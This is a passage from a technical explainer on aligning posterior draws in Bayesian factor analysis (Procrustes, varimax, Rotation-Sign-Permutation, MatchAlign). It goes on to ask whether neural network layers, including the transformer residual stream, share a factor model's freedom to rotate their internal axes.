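where the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared entries. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and Peter Schönemann published an exact solution in 1966. Multiplying out the square gives

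‖Λ⁽ᵗ⁾‖² + ‖Λ\*‖² − 2 tr(RᵀM), with M = Λ⁽ᵗ⁾ᵀΛ\*

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes tr(RᵀM) as large as possible. Any square matrix has a singular value decomposition M = UDVᵀ, in which U and V are orthogonal and D is diagonal with no negative entries. Reordering the product inside the trace gives

tr(RᵀM) = tr(DW), with W = VᵀRᵀU

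W is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace is largest when W is the identity matrix, which gives R = UVᵀ. M is only q × q, so the calculation is fast even with hundreds of tests.

Suppose the reference matrix has the verbal and mathematical axes of the six-test example, and a draw is that matrix rotated by 45 degrees. Then M is 1.92 times the matrix of the reverse rotation, so the solution turns the draw back by exactly 45 degrees.

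Researchers don't know a suitable reference in advance, but they can start from one of the draws, align the others to it, replace the reference with the average of the aligned draws, and repeat. The draws will then agree with each other, but their shared orientation is still arbitrary. If the starting draw's axes were 30 degrees away from the verbal and mathematical ones, the average's axes would stay about 30 degrees away too. Kaufmann and Pape note that one final rotation remains open, and Aßmann and his colleagues suggest using varimax to choose it.

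### Varimax first, signed permutations second

Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras reverse the order in a method called Rotation-Sign-Permutation (RSP). It has four steps:

1. Apply varimax to every draw separately. The remaining differences between draws should then be mostly signed permutations.
2. Average the rotated draws to obtain a reference matrix.
3. For each draw, find the signed permutation of its columns that brings it closest to the reference, again measured by the sum of squared differences.
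4. Average the newly arranged draws to obtain a better reference, and return to step 3 until the total distance stops falling.

They illustrate the method with ten draws for three variables and two factors. One draw changes as follows.

| | As drawn | After varimax | After the signed permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1 | 0.02, 0.00 | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.01, −0.02 |
| Variable 2 | −0.63, 0.55 | −0.84, 0.06 | 0.06, 0.84 |
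| Variable 3 | 0.47, 0.71 | −0.05, 0.86 | 0.86, 0.05 |

The first reference is poor because the draws still have different signs and orders. Its largest entry is only 0.20 in absolute value, but its small nonzero entries are enough to align the draws. After one round, the reference has loadings of 0.85 and 0.83 where the draws have their large loadings, and the total distance has fallen from 13.76 to 0.55. Further rounds do not reduce it.

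The same procedure can align separate chains. After aligning the draws within each chain, Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras apply steps 2 to 4 to the chains' average matrices, then apply each chain's resulting rearrangement to all of its draws. They also tried oblique rotation instead of varimax and got essentially the same results, although Poworoznek and colleagues had warned that oblique solutions might not be comparable.

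Step 3 takes the most computation. Ten factors have billions of signed permutations, too many to try for every draw. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras reduce the work by finding the best column order for each of the 2^q possible sign patterns, where q is the number of factors. This is an assignment problem, like giving q jobs to q workers at the lowest total cost when the cost of every pairing is known. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, solves such problems without trying every order. Ten factors still require solving 1,024 assignment problems per draw, or more than ten million for each pass through 10,000 draws.

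For more than about ten factors, the method therefore uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to avoid getting stuck at a local optimum. The "full" version randomly changes both the signs and the order of the factors. The "partial" version randomly changes only the signs and finds the order by solving an assignment problem.

### Why one assignment problem is enough

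The search through sign patterns turns out to be unnecessary. Let a be a column of the draw, b a column of the reference, and s the sign, 1 or −1, that the draw's column receives. The squared distance between them is

‖sa − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2s(a·b)

where a·b is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. Every column takes part in exactly one pair, so the squared lengths add up to the same total in every arrangement. Only the inner products matter, and the best sign for a pair is simply the sign of a·b. That choice doesn't depend on how the other columns are paired or signed. With the best sign, the pair contributes |a·b|, so the whole problem is to pair the columns in the way that makes the sum of absolute inner products largest. This is a single assignment problem, and the signs can be read off afterwards.

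For the draw in the table, after varimax, the absolute inner products with the final reference are as follows.

| | Reference column 1 | Reference column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Column 1 of the draw | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Column 2 of the draw | 0.72 | 0.08 |

Swapping the columns gives a total of 1.43, compared with 0.13 for leaving them in place. The draw's first column has a negative inner product with reference column 2, so it also changes sign. The longer search gives the same result.

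Loyal and Chen (2023), in *A Spike-and-Slab Prior for Dimension Selection in Generalized Linear Network Eigenmodels*, use this shortcut for models of networks, in which the members' hidden positions can also be reordered and flipped. The Hungarian method's running time grows with the cube of the number of columns, whereas the number of sign patterns doubles with each additional column. Rey-Sáez and Revuelta (2026), in *An Efficient Rotation-Sign-Permutation Algorithm*, built the shortcut into RSP. They report that exact alignment takes negligible extra time even with many factors and is more accurate than approximate methods.

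The algorithm finds the globally optimal match between a draw and a given reference. However, the reference comes from repeated averaging, which can stop at an arrangement that no single step improves even though a better one exists. A researcher can check for this by starting from several different references. The documentation of BayesianEFA, which includes the algorithm, describes the solution as globally optimal, but that is true only of the matching.

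### A greedy alternative

Before this improvement, Poworoznek and colleagues had tried to speed up alignment in a different way. Their method, MatchAlign, also starts by applying varimax to each draw, but then uses one draw as a fixed reference, called the pivot. They choose the draw with the median condition number because the pivot should be typical. The condition number is the largest singular value of the loading matrix divided by the smallest, and it is high when some combination of the columns is close to zero.

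MatchAlign then matches columns one at a time. It takes the longest column of a draw, compares it with every column of the pivot and with the negative of each, and assigns it to the closest. It then removes that pivot column from the list, so that no other column of the draw can be assigned to it, and continues with the next column of the draw. Assigning two columns to the same pivot column would duplicate or lose information and change the covariance matrix. With ten factors, this procedure takes only 110 comparisons per draw.

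MatchAlign matches columns greedily, making the best choice at each step without accounting for later ones. Suppose all columns have length 1, and column A of a draw has inner products of 0.60 and 0.58 with the two pivot columns, while column B has 0.55 and 0.10. If MatchAlign starts with A, it pairs A with the first pivot column and leaves B with the second, for a total of 0.70. The opposite pairing gives 0.58 + 0.55 = 1.13. Solving an assignment problem would give the better pairing because it chooses all the pairs together.

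In simulations, Poworoznek and colleagues found that MatchAlign was about 10 times as fast as RSP with full annealing for five or ten factors, and about 100 times as fast for 25 or 50. To measure accuracy, they calculated the covariance ΛΛᵀ in two ways, by averaging ΛΛᵀ over the draws and by averaging the aligned loadings, then multiplying the resulting matrix by its transpose. The two results differ greatly if the draws are misaligned. For example, if a loading is 0.8 in half of the draws and −0.8 in the other half, the average of its square is 0.64, but the square of its average is zero. Even with perfect alignment, the results differ slightly because of the loading's variance, which is 0.0016 for a standard deviation of 0.04.

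The table gives this gap for simulated tests in three groups, each of which loads mainly on one factor. The best method in each row has the value 1.

| Tests and factors | MatchAlign | RSP exact | RSP partial annealing | RSP full annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tests, 5 factors | 3.55 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.56 |
| 50 tests, 10 factors | 1.33 | 1 | 1.13 | 3.94 |
| 100 tests, 5 factors | 2.84 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
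| 100 tests, 10 factors | 1.30 | 1 | 1.05 | 2.50 |

Poworoznek and colleagues describe MatchAlign as generally comparable in accuracy to exact RSP. This is fair for loadings without group structure, where MatchAlign's gap was at most 1.26 times the smallest gap, but with five factors and grouped tests its gap was about three times that of exact RSP. The speed comparison was also against an annealing search, which can now be replaced by solving a single assignment problem.

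MatchAlign did much better than full annealing on real data. Poworoznek and colleagues fitted a 25-factor model to measurements of 107 chemicals in 4,468 people from a US health survey. MatchAlign aligned the draws in about 16 seconds. Full annealing failed to align some of them and left a gap about 20 times as large as MatchAlign's.

### Grouping factors by correlation

In 2017, Sylvia Kaufmann and Christian Schumacher pooled the factors from all draws and sorted them into clusters, instead of matching whole matrices to a reference. They used k-medoids clustering, which chooses some of the factors as representatives and assigns every other factor to the representative it resembles most. They measured resemblance by absolute correlation, so a factor and its flipped copy go in the same cluster. They then flipped factors where necessary so that most of the nonzero loadings in each cluster were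 positive.

Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras tried Kaufmann and Schumacher's clustering method on simulated data with eight variables and two factors. The aligned loadings still had several separate peaks, a sign that the clusters contained mismatched factors. They attribute this to their model, whose loadings include no exact zeros, whereas the method was designed for sparse models. The method also needs a lot of memory because it compares every factor with every other. Two factors in each of 10,000 draws make 20,000 factors and about 200 million pairs.

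Kaufmann and Pape use a newer version that fits a statistical model of the clusters, with more clusters than factors so that some can remain empty. They keep a draw only if each of its factors falls into a different cluster. Unlike matching to a single reference, this version can detect when different groups of draws contain different sets of factors.

### Too many factors

A researcher rarely knows the right number of factors. If the model has too many, some columns of the loading matrix should contain only noise, and a good alignment should make these columns easy to spot. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras call a column redundant if the range of plausible values for every loading in it includes zero. They take these ranges from a 99 percent simultaneous credible region, which contains all the loadings at once with 99 percent posterior probability.

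They tested this rule on 150 simulated data sets with two to six real factors and 18 to 24 variables, fitting models with up to eight factors. The number of non-redundant columns was closer to the true number of factors after RSP than after Procrustes alignment, even though they had added a final varimax rotation to the Procrustes results. RSP did about as well as a specialised method that estimates the number of factors during fitting.

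Another simulation had 200 variables, 180 observations and two real factors. RSP gave the correct number for fitted models with two to six factors, while Procrustes alignment gave three when the model had five or six. A likely reason is that a free rotation can turn the noise in each draw towards the noise in the reference, making a meaningless column look consistent. A signed permutation is much less able to do this. With six factors, however, exact RSP took 2,460 seconds, while Procrustes alignment took 12.

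Poor alignment can also hide real factors. In a simulation with 35 real factors and a 50-factor model, RSP with partial annealing correctly marked 15 columns as redundant. Full annealing found a worse arrangement and marked 29, because mismatched columns made the ranges so wide that 14 real factors looked like noise.

Redundant columns are hard to align, because a column near zero is almost equally close to any other such column and to its own negative. Poworoznek and colleagues argue that this does little harm, since mixing up these columns barely changes their averages. Similar columns cause more trouble. In the earlier example where varimax hid a dominant general ability, both columns have loadings of 0.636 and 0.354, in opposite orders. The correct match gives a total inner product of 3.18 and the wrong match gives 2.70, so modest noise could cause a mistake. For the six tests with separate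 verbal and mathematical factors, the correct match gives 3.84 and the wrong match gives zero.

Adding an unnecessary factor can make the loadings on other factors less certain. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras fitted factor models to daily returns on six currencies from 1992 to 1995. With two factors, they estimated the Japanese yen's loading on the second factor at 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.09. With a third factor, which the fit to the data gave little reason to add and which they classified as redundant under their rule, the estimate rose to 0.61 and the standard deviation to 0.28.

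### The Grant-White school data

The best-known example in this literature is a set of mental test scores that Karl Holzinger and Frances Swineford published in 1939. Papastamoulis and Ntzoufras used the scores of 145 pupils at the Grant-White school in Chicago on nine tests, three each of visual perception, verbal ability and speed. They fitted models with three and four factors and aligned the draws with RSP.

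The three-factor model recovers the three groups, with one exception. The last speed test, in which pupils quickly tell straight capital letters from curved ones, loads 0.54 on speed and 0.45 on visual perception, which makes sense because the task requires both.

The verbal factor looks different in the two models:

| Verbal test | Three-factor model, factor 1 | Four-factor model, factor 4 |
|---|---|---|
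| Paragraph comprehension | −0.89 | 0.89 |
| Sentence completion | −0.84 | 0.84 |
| Word meaning | −0.84 | 0.83 |

The loadings are almost identical apart from their sign, and the factor has moved from the first column to the last. RSP aligns the draws within each fit, but it does not align one fit with another. Someone who compared the two tables column by column might conclude that adding a factor had reversed the meaning of the first factor. In the three-factor model, a pupil with good verbal skills has a low score on the factor, so "verbal difficulty" would be a more natural name. Either sign is correct, and a further signed permutation would align the two fits.

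The first factor of the four-factor model has average loadings of 0.47 on the visual perception test and 0.48 on the test with capital letters, but the rule marks it as redundant because these loadings are very uncertain. In the three-factor model, the visual perception test clearly loads on the visual factor, at 0.64. In the four-factor model, that loading falls to 0.41 and its range includes zero. The surplus factor seems to capture part of the real visual factor.

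### What alignment leaves out

Awaya, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report in *Tree-Embedded Bayesian Factor Models for Multidimensional Categorical Distributions* that post-processing tended to increase the errors in their simulations, sometimes noticeably. Their model of how the mix of ages and genders varies between places starts with a generous number of factors. In post-processing, they first keep only the factors that explain more than a set share of the variation, such as 5 percent, and refit the model with that smaller number. They then align the draws with RSP. They attribute the extra error to the discarded factors, which are the only plausible source because alignment only rotates, reorders or flips the axes and so doesn't change the fit of any draw.

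A more serious limitation is that alignment can make the results look more certain than they are. If the six test scores came from the two biological causes described earlier, varimax would still turn every draw to the verbal and mathematical axes, and the aligned loadings would cluster tightly around 0.8 and zero. The draws would agree on the axes because the researcher applied the same rule to each, so a standard deviation of 0.04 would describe the uncertainty about the loadings on those axes, but not about whether those are the right axes.

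The choice of rule matters most when the data have several sparse solutions. In the earlier example with twelve tests, varimax had no preferred angle, so random variation would determine each draw's angle and no signed permutation could align the draws. In less extreme cases, varimax may rotate every draw to similar axes that lie between the sparse solutions, and the aligned results would not show that these solutions exist.

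Kaufmann and Pape offer two ways to look for rotations that allow many zero loadings. One begins with Procrustes alignment and calculates, for each variable, an ellipse (an ellipsoid with more than two factors) in factor space that contains most of the aligned draws of its loadings. If the ellipse crosses an axis, the variable may load on that factor alone, and if it contains the origin, the variable may not load on any factor. The method then searches for the rotation at which the ellipses allow the most zeros. To find a second solution, it repeats the search with a penalty for rotations that are close to the first after reordering the factors or flipping their signs.

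The other way uses a prior that favours exact zeros. An algorithm with this prior tends to find one sparse solution and stay there, so Kaufmann and Pape start further chains from randomly rotated draws of the first chain. They then cluster the factors and note which ones occur in the same draws. Each frequent combination is a separate solution.

In one simulation with two factors, a variable has loadings of 0.81 and −0.72 in one solution, and 0.06 and −1.08 in another whose axes are rotated by 45 degrees. The variable depends on both factors in the first solution but almost entirely on one in the second. Averaging the draws from both solutions would give loadings that match neither. In the inflation and growth data, strong factors that affect most sectors or countries appear in every solution. Each weak factor can be found alongside the strong ones, but the data are not informative enough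 to establish all the weak factors at once.

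## Does a neural network have the same freedom to rotate its internal axes?

In a factor model, the loadings and the factors are both unknown, so one argument about rotation covers both. A neural network raises two separate questions. The first is which changes to the weights leave the outputs unchanged for every input. If such a change can rotate a layer's activations, that layer's axes are a convention, as they are in a factor model. The second is which ways of splitting a single trained network's fixed activations into feature directions are equally good. The architecture determines the answer to the first question, but it doesn't limit how a researcher describes the activations afterwards.

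### Linear layers and ReLU layers

The simplest case is a network with two linear layers, h = W₁x and y = W₂h, where x is the input, h the hidden activation and y the output. For any invertible matrix A,

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The hidden activation becomes Ah and the output stays the same. A factor model with correlated factors has the same freedom. Many training runs also penalise the sum of the squared weights. Singh (2026) points out in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that rotation doesn't change this penalty. Stretching an axis of the best solution, however, increases it. With the penalty, two linear layers therefore resemble a factor model with uncorrelated factors of fixed scale.

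Most networks place a nonlinear function between the linear layers. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero and acts on each coordinate, or neuron, separately. Suppose that two neurons receive the inputs (0, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees, applying ReLU and rotating back gives a different result:

(0, 1) → (−0.707, 0.707) → (0, 0.707) → (0.5, 0.5)

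The next layer now receives 0.5 from each neuron instead of 0 and 1, so the rotation has changed what the network computes.

ReLU only allows changes that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number. To prove this, suppose that ReLU(Bz) = A·ReLU(z) for every z, with A and B invertible, so that the next layer could undo A. Write bⱼ for column j of B. If z is −1 on neuron j and zero elsewhere, the right side is zero, so bⱼ has no negative entries. If z is +1 on neuron j and zero elsewhere, the equation makes column j of A equal to bⱼ. Now let z be +1 on neuron j, −t on another neuron k, and zero elsewhere. The right side is still bⱼ, but the left side is ReLU(bⱼ − t·bₖ), and a large t makes this zero in every row where bₖ is positive. So bⱼ must be zero in those rows, and no two columns of B have a nonzero entry in the same row. Since B is invertible, each column must then have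 exactly one nonzero entry, which is positive, so B only reorders and rescales the neurons.

ReLU neurons have no sign indeterminacy, because ReLU(−1) is 0 rather than −1. Tanh neurons can change sign as well as order, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). This gives the same signed permutations that remain in a factor model after varimax. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) classifies the parts of a network by the changes they allow. It lists several elementwise functions besides ReLU, including GELU and tanh, as allowing only reordering, which omits tanh's sign change.

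### The residual stream

Modern language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector. A series of blocks adds to this vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Each block multiplies the stream by an input matrix, applies a nonlinear operation, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream. The nonlinear operation acts inside the block, so it doesn't fix the axes of the stream.

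Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, prove that any orthogonal matrix Q can rotate the stream without changing the model's output. Write the stream as a row vector x. The matrices that write to it, which are the embedding matrix that produces the initial vectors and the output matrix of each block, become

W → WQ

and the matrices that read from it, which are the input matrix of each block and the final matrix that produces the predictions, become

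W → QᵀW

The stream is now xQ instead of x. Each block still receives xQQᵀW = xW, so it computes the same thing. Where it used to add z, it now adds zQ, and the sum is (x + z)Q. The final matrix removes the rotation in the same way. *ARO* (2026) emphasises that all layers must share one rotation because they all add to the same stream. A model with a stream of 1,280 coordinates therefore has 1,280 × 1,279 / 2 = 818,560 free angles, however many layers it has.

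The proof depends on the normalisation step before each block. RMSNorm divides the vector by its length, up to a constant factor. Rotation preserves length, so normalising and then rotating gives the same result as rotating and then normalising. A matrix that stretched the stream would change the lengths, so there is less freedom here than in two linear layers. Most models also multiply each normalised coordinate by a learned scale, which would interfere with the rotation. *QuaRot* (2024) therefore first absorbs these scales into the neighbouring weights.

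LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, also subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. The subtraction turns the vector (1, 1) into zero, but if the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to (0, 1.414), the subtraction gives (−0.707, 0.707). Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the matrices that write to the residual stream, and the scales into the matrices that read from it. The converted model computes the same function using only RMSNorm, so its stream can be rotated freely.

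Engineers use this freedom to compress models. Ashkboos and colleagues rotated activations onto their principal components and deleted the weakest components. This removed up to 25 percent of the parameters of Llama 2 70B while keeping 99 percent of its performance on test tasks. QuaRot uses rotation to spread out extreme values before rounding the model's numbers to four bits.

Inside a block, the freedom depends on the operation. An attention head, which decides how much each token draws on the others, computes its scores from the product of the query and key matrices. As with two linear layers, any invertible change that cancels in the product leaves the scores the same. There is less freedom in the many models that use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. The feed-forward layers apply a function to each neuron separately,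 so their axes can't be rotated without changing the network's output.

### Training favours some axes

A layer has a privileged basis if there is reason to expect its individual coordinates to differ from random directions. ReLU gives a layer a privileged basis by design. The residual stream also has one in practice, although the rotation argument implies that it should not. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times as large as any other. If the axes were arbitrary, a strong feature would normally be spread over many coordinates.

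Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They measured kurtosis across the coordinates of each activation, rather than across many observations of one factor. If features point in random directions, the coordinates should look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the same activations lowered it to almost exactly 3. But a value of 3 would not prove that the axes are arbitrary, because the features might be Gaussian.

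Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that works identically on any axes, and the extreme values remained. Rotating the modified model's weights after training changed its loss, a measure of prediction error, by less than changing the random seed does. Because the trained model worked about equally well on other axes, its alignment with particular axes had to come from training.

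Elhage and colleagues then trained a model with a fixed rotation between the stream and the blocks. The extreme values appeared on the axes that the blocks used, not on the stream's own axes. When every read and write had its own rotation, the extreme values almost disappeared. Both models performed as well as the original, so a transformer can work without these special axes. They suspected that Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting weights during training, caused the extreme values, but they had not tested this directly.

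Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to that weight. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On the first step, this leaves only the gradient's sign, so for a gradient of (3, 1), Adam's step is proportional to (1, 1). If we rotate the weights by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.414, 2.828) and the step is still proportional to (1, 1), but rotating (1, 1) back gives (1.414, 0). The rotation therefore changes Adam's path even though the loss is the same. Singh notes that signed permutations, which reorder the weights or flip their signs, don't change the path in this way.

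In *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value. With SGD, it stayed near the Gaussian value throughout, although the model needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Adam is only part of the explanation. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained models with 130 million parameters and varied both the training algorithm and the architecture. Their OrthoAdam algorithm rotates the gradients by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's calculation, and rotates the resulting step back. Unless otherwise noted in the table, the models have a single scale in each normalisation layer and a modified attention function that lets a head ignore all tokens.

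| Training method and architecture | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam, one normalisation scale per coordinate | 380.9 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary attention function | 323.0 |

The extreme values return under OrthoAdam when each coordinate has its own scale. An engineer can merge those scales into other weights after training, but during training each one is a separate parameter tied to a particular axis.

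*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) suggests that a model might use one very large coordinate to shrink the others. The large coordinate increases the vector's length, so RMSNorm scales every coordinate down, and the learned scale can then shrink the large one further. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, adding a learned scale before normalisation removed the coordinate that was always large and reduced the peak activation from 1,960 to 988. A large component in any direction would increase the length equally well, but the learned scale acts on each coordinate separately, so it can suppress that component alone only if the component lies on an axis. This would fit Kaul and colleagues' result.

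Singh tested whether Adam only rotates the axes or also changes what the network learns. He trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The query and key matrices in each pair differed only by a rotation, so both networks initially computed the same function. Under SGD, they stayed equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the product of the query and key matrices differed by 56 percent. In a similar experiment on text, Singh aligned each pair trained with Adam using Procrustes alignment, then averaged their weights. The averaged model's loss was still 0.052 nats higher, so the networks differed by more than a rotation. Averaging pairs trained with methods that respect rotation barely raised the loss.

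Some of the axes that Adam favours may help training. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. This is compatible with the finding of Elhage and colleagues, because Elhage's group rotated only the connection between the residual stream and the blocks.

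A few coordinates can be extreme without the axes representing concepts. Kaul and colleagues think these coordinates are artefacts of training, because the same ones are large whatever the text. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary coordinates in 12 language models after excluding tokens with unusually large activations. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. The correlation averaged 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but positive for all 12 pairs. The original axes also matched grammatical and semantic features slightly better than random ones did.

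A rotation chosen to maximise the match did much better than the original axes, both on these features and in the comparisons between models. In networks of five sizes, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after training. Training therefore makes the axes of the residual stream somewhat meaningful, but most of the structure that models share does not lie along them.

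### What the freedom does to similarity

Rotation preserves the angles between vectors, but stretching an axis does not. Stretching can therefore change cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which researchers often use to judge how similar two words or features are.

Word embeddings are vectors that represent words. Some models learn them by making the dot product of a word's vector w and a context's vector c predict how often the two occur together. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every w by Aw and every c by (A⁻¹)ᵀc leaves these dot products unchanged but can change the cosines between words. For example, two words with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of zero. Tripling the first coordinate gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Dividing that coordinate by three instead gives a cosine of −0.8. If the context vectors change to match,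 the model's predictions are the same in all three cases.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study linear recommendation models, which multiply two matrices to predict what a user will choose. They show that a common training objective, which penalises only the size of the product, allows every axis to have an arbitrary scale. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted choice of scales gives every pair of different items a cosine similarity of zero. In simulated data with 1,000 items in five clusters, different scales gave very different patterns of similarity. Penalising the two matrices separately makes the cosine similarities unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether these are the best measure of meaning.

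They only expect similar problems in deep networks, but the last step of a transformer is a clear example. If the final normalisation layer has a learned scale for each coordinate, doubling one scale and halving the matching weights in the prediction matrix leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between the vectors that the matrix assigns to different words.

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed a remedy in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024). They replace the dot product of two such word vectors, u and v, with a causal inner product:

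⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

Here C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the model's vocabulary. If an invertible matrix A changes all the vectors, C becomes ACAᵀ, and the two changes cancel:

(Au)ᵀ(ACAᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀC⁻¹v

In the two-word example, suppose C was the identity matrix before the first coordinate was tripled. Tripling it makes the variances 9 and 1, so the corrected product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is 9/9 − 1 = 0, as it was originally. This is equivalent to whitening the word vectors and taking an ordinary dot product.

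Park, Choe and Veitch call their inner product causal because they want concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, to be at right angles. This requirement doesn't fully determine the formula, since it leaves a free scale for each concept, which they set to one. The result also depends on the vocabulary, in which a rare word fragment counts as much as a common word. Whitening removes arbitrary stretching but not rotation, so the causal inner product can make similarities well defined, but it doesn't identify which directions represent concepts.

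### Which layers resemble a factor model

The table compares the exact freedom that each part of a network allows, before any effects of training.

| Part of the network | Changes that leave the output unchanged | Nearest factor model |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear layers | Any invertible matrix | Correlated factors with free scales |
| Query and key matrices without rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix in each head | Correlated factors with free scales |
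| Residual stream with RMSNorm, scales absorbed | One rotation or reflection for the whole network | Uncorrelated factors with variance one |
| Tanh neurons | Reordering and sign changes | Factors after varimax |
| ReLU neurons | Reordering and positive rescaling | No close equivalent |

The residual stream is the closest match to the standard factor model, although Adam slightly favors its coordinate axes, while the likelihood of a Gaussian factor model favors no axes. ReLU neurons are the furthest from that model because rotating them would change the function the network computes.

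Fixed axes are not necessarily interpretable. Suppose that French text adds (1, 1) to the activations of two ReLU neurons and legal text adds (1, 0). The first neuron then responds to both, and the direction for French lies between the axes. A researcher can describe these activations as h = Dc, where the columns of D are feature directions and c holds the amount of each. For any invertible A, h = (DA)(A⁻¹c) is an equally exact description. Both descriptions leave the network's weights unchanged, so the fact that ReLU prevents rotating the weights does not help the researcher choose between them.

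The architecture leaves the axes of the residual stream free, but certain directions may still stand out in a trained model's activations, for example if the amounts of different concepts are independent and non-Gaussian, as ICA requires, or if most of them are zero, as sparse autoencoders assume. Rotating the weights would not make those directions ambiguous, because the directions would rotate with the activations.

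## Do separate training runs learn the same representation, and can ICA line up the axes?

Rotating a network's weights gives a second network that computes the same function. But two separate training runs start from different random weights, and their activations could have no simple relation to each other. For many networks, a theorem guarantees that if two runs produce exactly the same output probabilities, a single linear map turns one run's last-layer activations into the other's.

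### The last layer

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for networks that end in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Most language models and image classifiers belong to this family. Write f(x) for the last hidden layer's activation on input x, and g(y) for the weight vector of output y, such as a token in a language model's vocabulary. The probability of y is

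p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. It is the same for every output, so it cancels when we compare two outputs a and b:

log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b))

Suppose that a second network, with activations f\* and weight vectors g\*, gives the same probabilities for every input. Then

f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f\*(x)·(g\*(a) − g\*(b))

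If the activations have M coordinates, take M pairs of outputs and put the difference vectors into the columns of two square matrices, L and L\*. The M equations become

Lᵀf(x) = L\*ᵀf\*(x), so f(x) = Af\*(x) with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L\*ᵀ

A does not depend on x, so the same linear map works for every input.

For example, suppose two networks each have two coordinates and three outputs. For some input, both networks give output 1 log-odds of 2 against output 3, and output 2 log-odds of 1 against output 3. If the first network's difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), its activation must be (2, 1). If the second network's are (1, 1) and (1, −1), its activation must be (1.5, 0.5), because 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

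The last step of the proof inverts L, so the M difference vectors must be linearly independent. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition, and a classifier needs at least M + 1 classes to meet it. With ten classes and 512 coordinates, only nine differences are independent. Any part of the activation at right angles to all nine has no effect on the output, so it could vary freely between runs. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 coordinates and about 50,000 tokens, so it meets the condition easily.

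The theorem establishes that representations are statistically identifiable up to an invertible linear map. As in a factor model with correlated factors, this leaves angles and lengths undetermined as well as axes. The theorem also assumes exactly equal probabilities, which would take unlimited data and perfect training. To measure how close real networks come to linear equivalence, Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of variables that correlate most. The average correlation is 1 if the sets are linear maps of each other. In small image models, it rose with more training, more data and more hidden units. Among four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more similar than the three earlier layers they tested. This is consistent with the theorem, although it strictly covers only networks of equal width, and these four differ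 in width.

### Nearly equal outputs

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two networks can output nearly equal probabilities even when their activations are far from any linear relation. Such pairs exist for any positive bound, however small, on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the networks' outputs, which is the average difference in log-probability, weighted by the first network's probabilities.

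The KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely outputs, whereas the equations in the proof above use their log-probabilities unweighted. If one language model gives a word a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, their log-probabilities differ by 6.9, but the difference adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence.

Nielsen and colleagues construct such a pair by giving all the weight vectors the same length and placing each input's activation near the vector of its correct output. The second network has the same vectors but assigns them to different outputs and moves the activations to match. If the vectors are long, both networks put almost all the probability on the same output. But their clusters of activations are arranged differently, and in general no linear map can turn one arrangement into the other. In a simulation, lengthening the vectors from 3 to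 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

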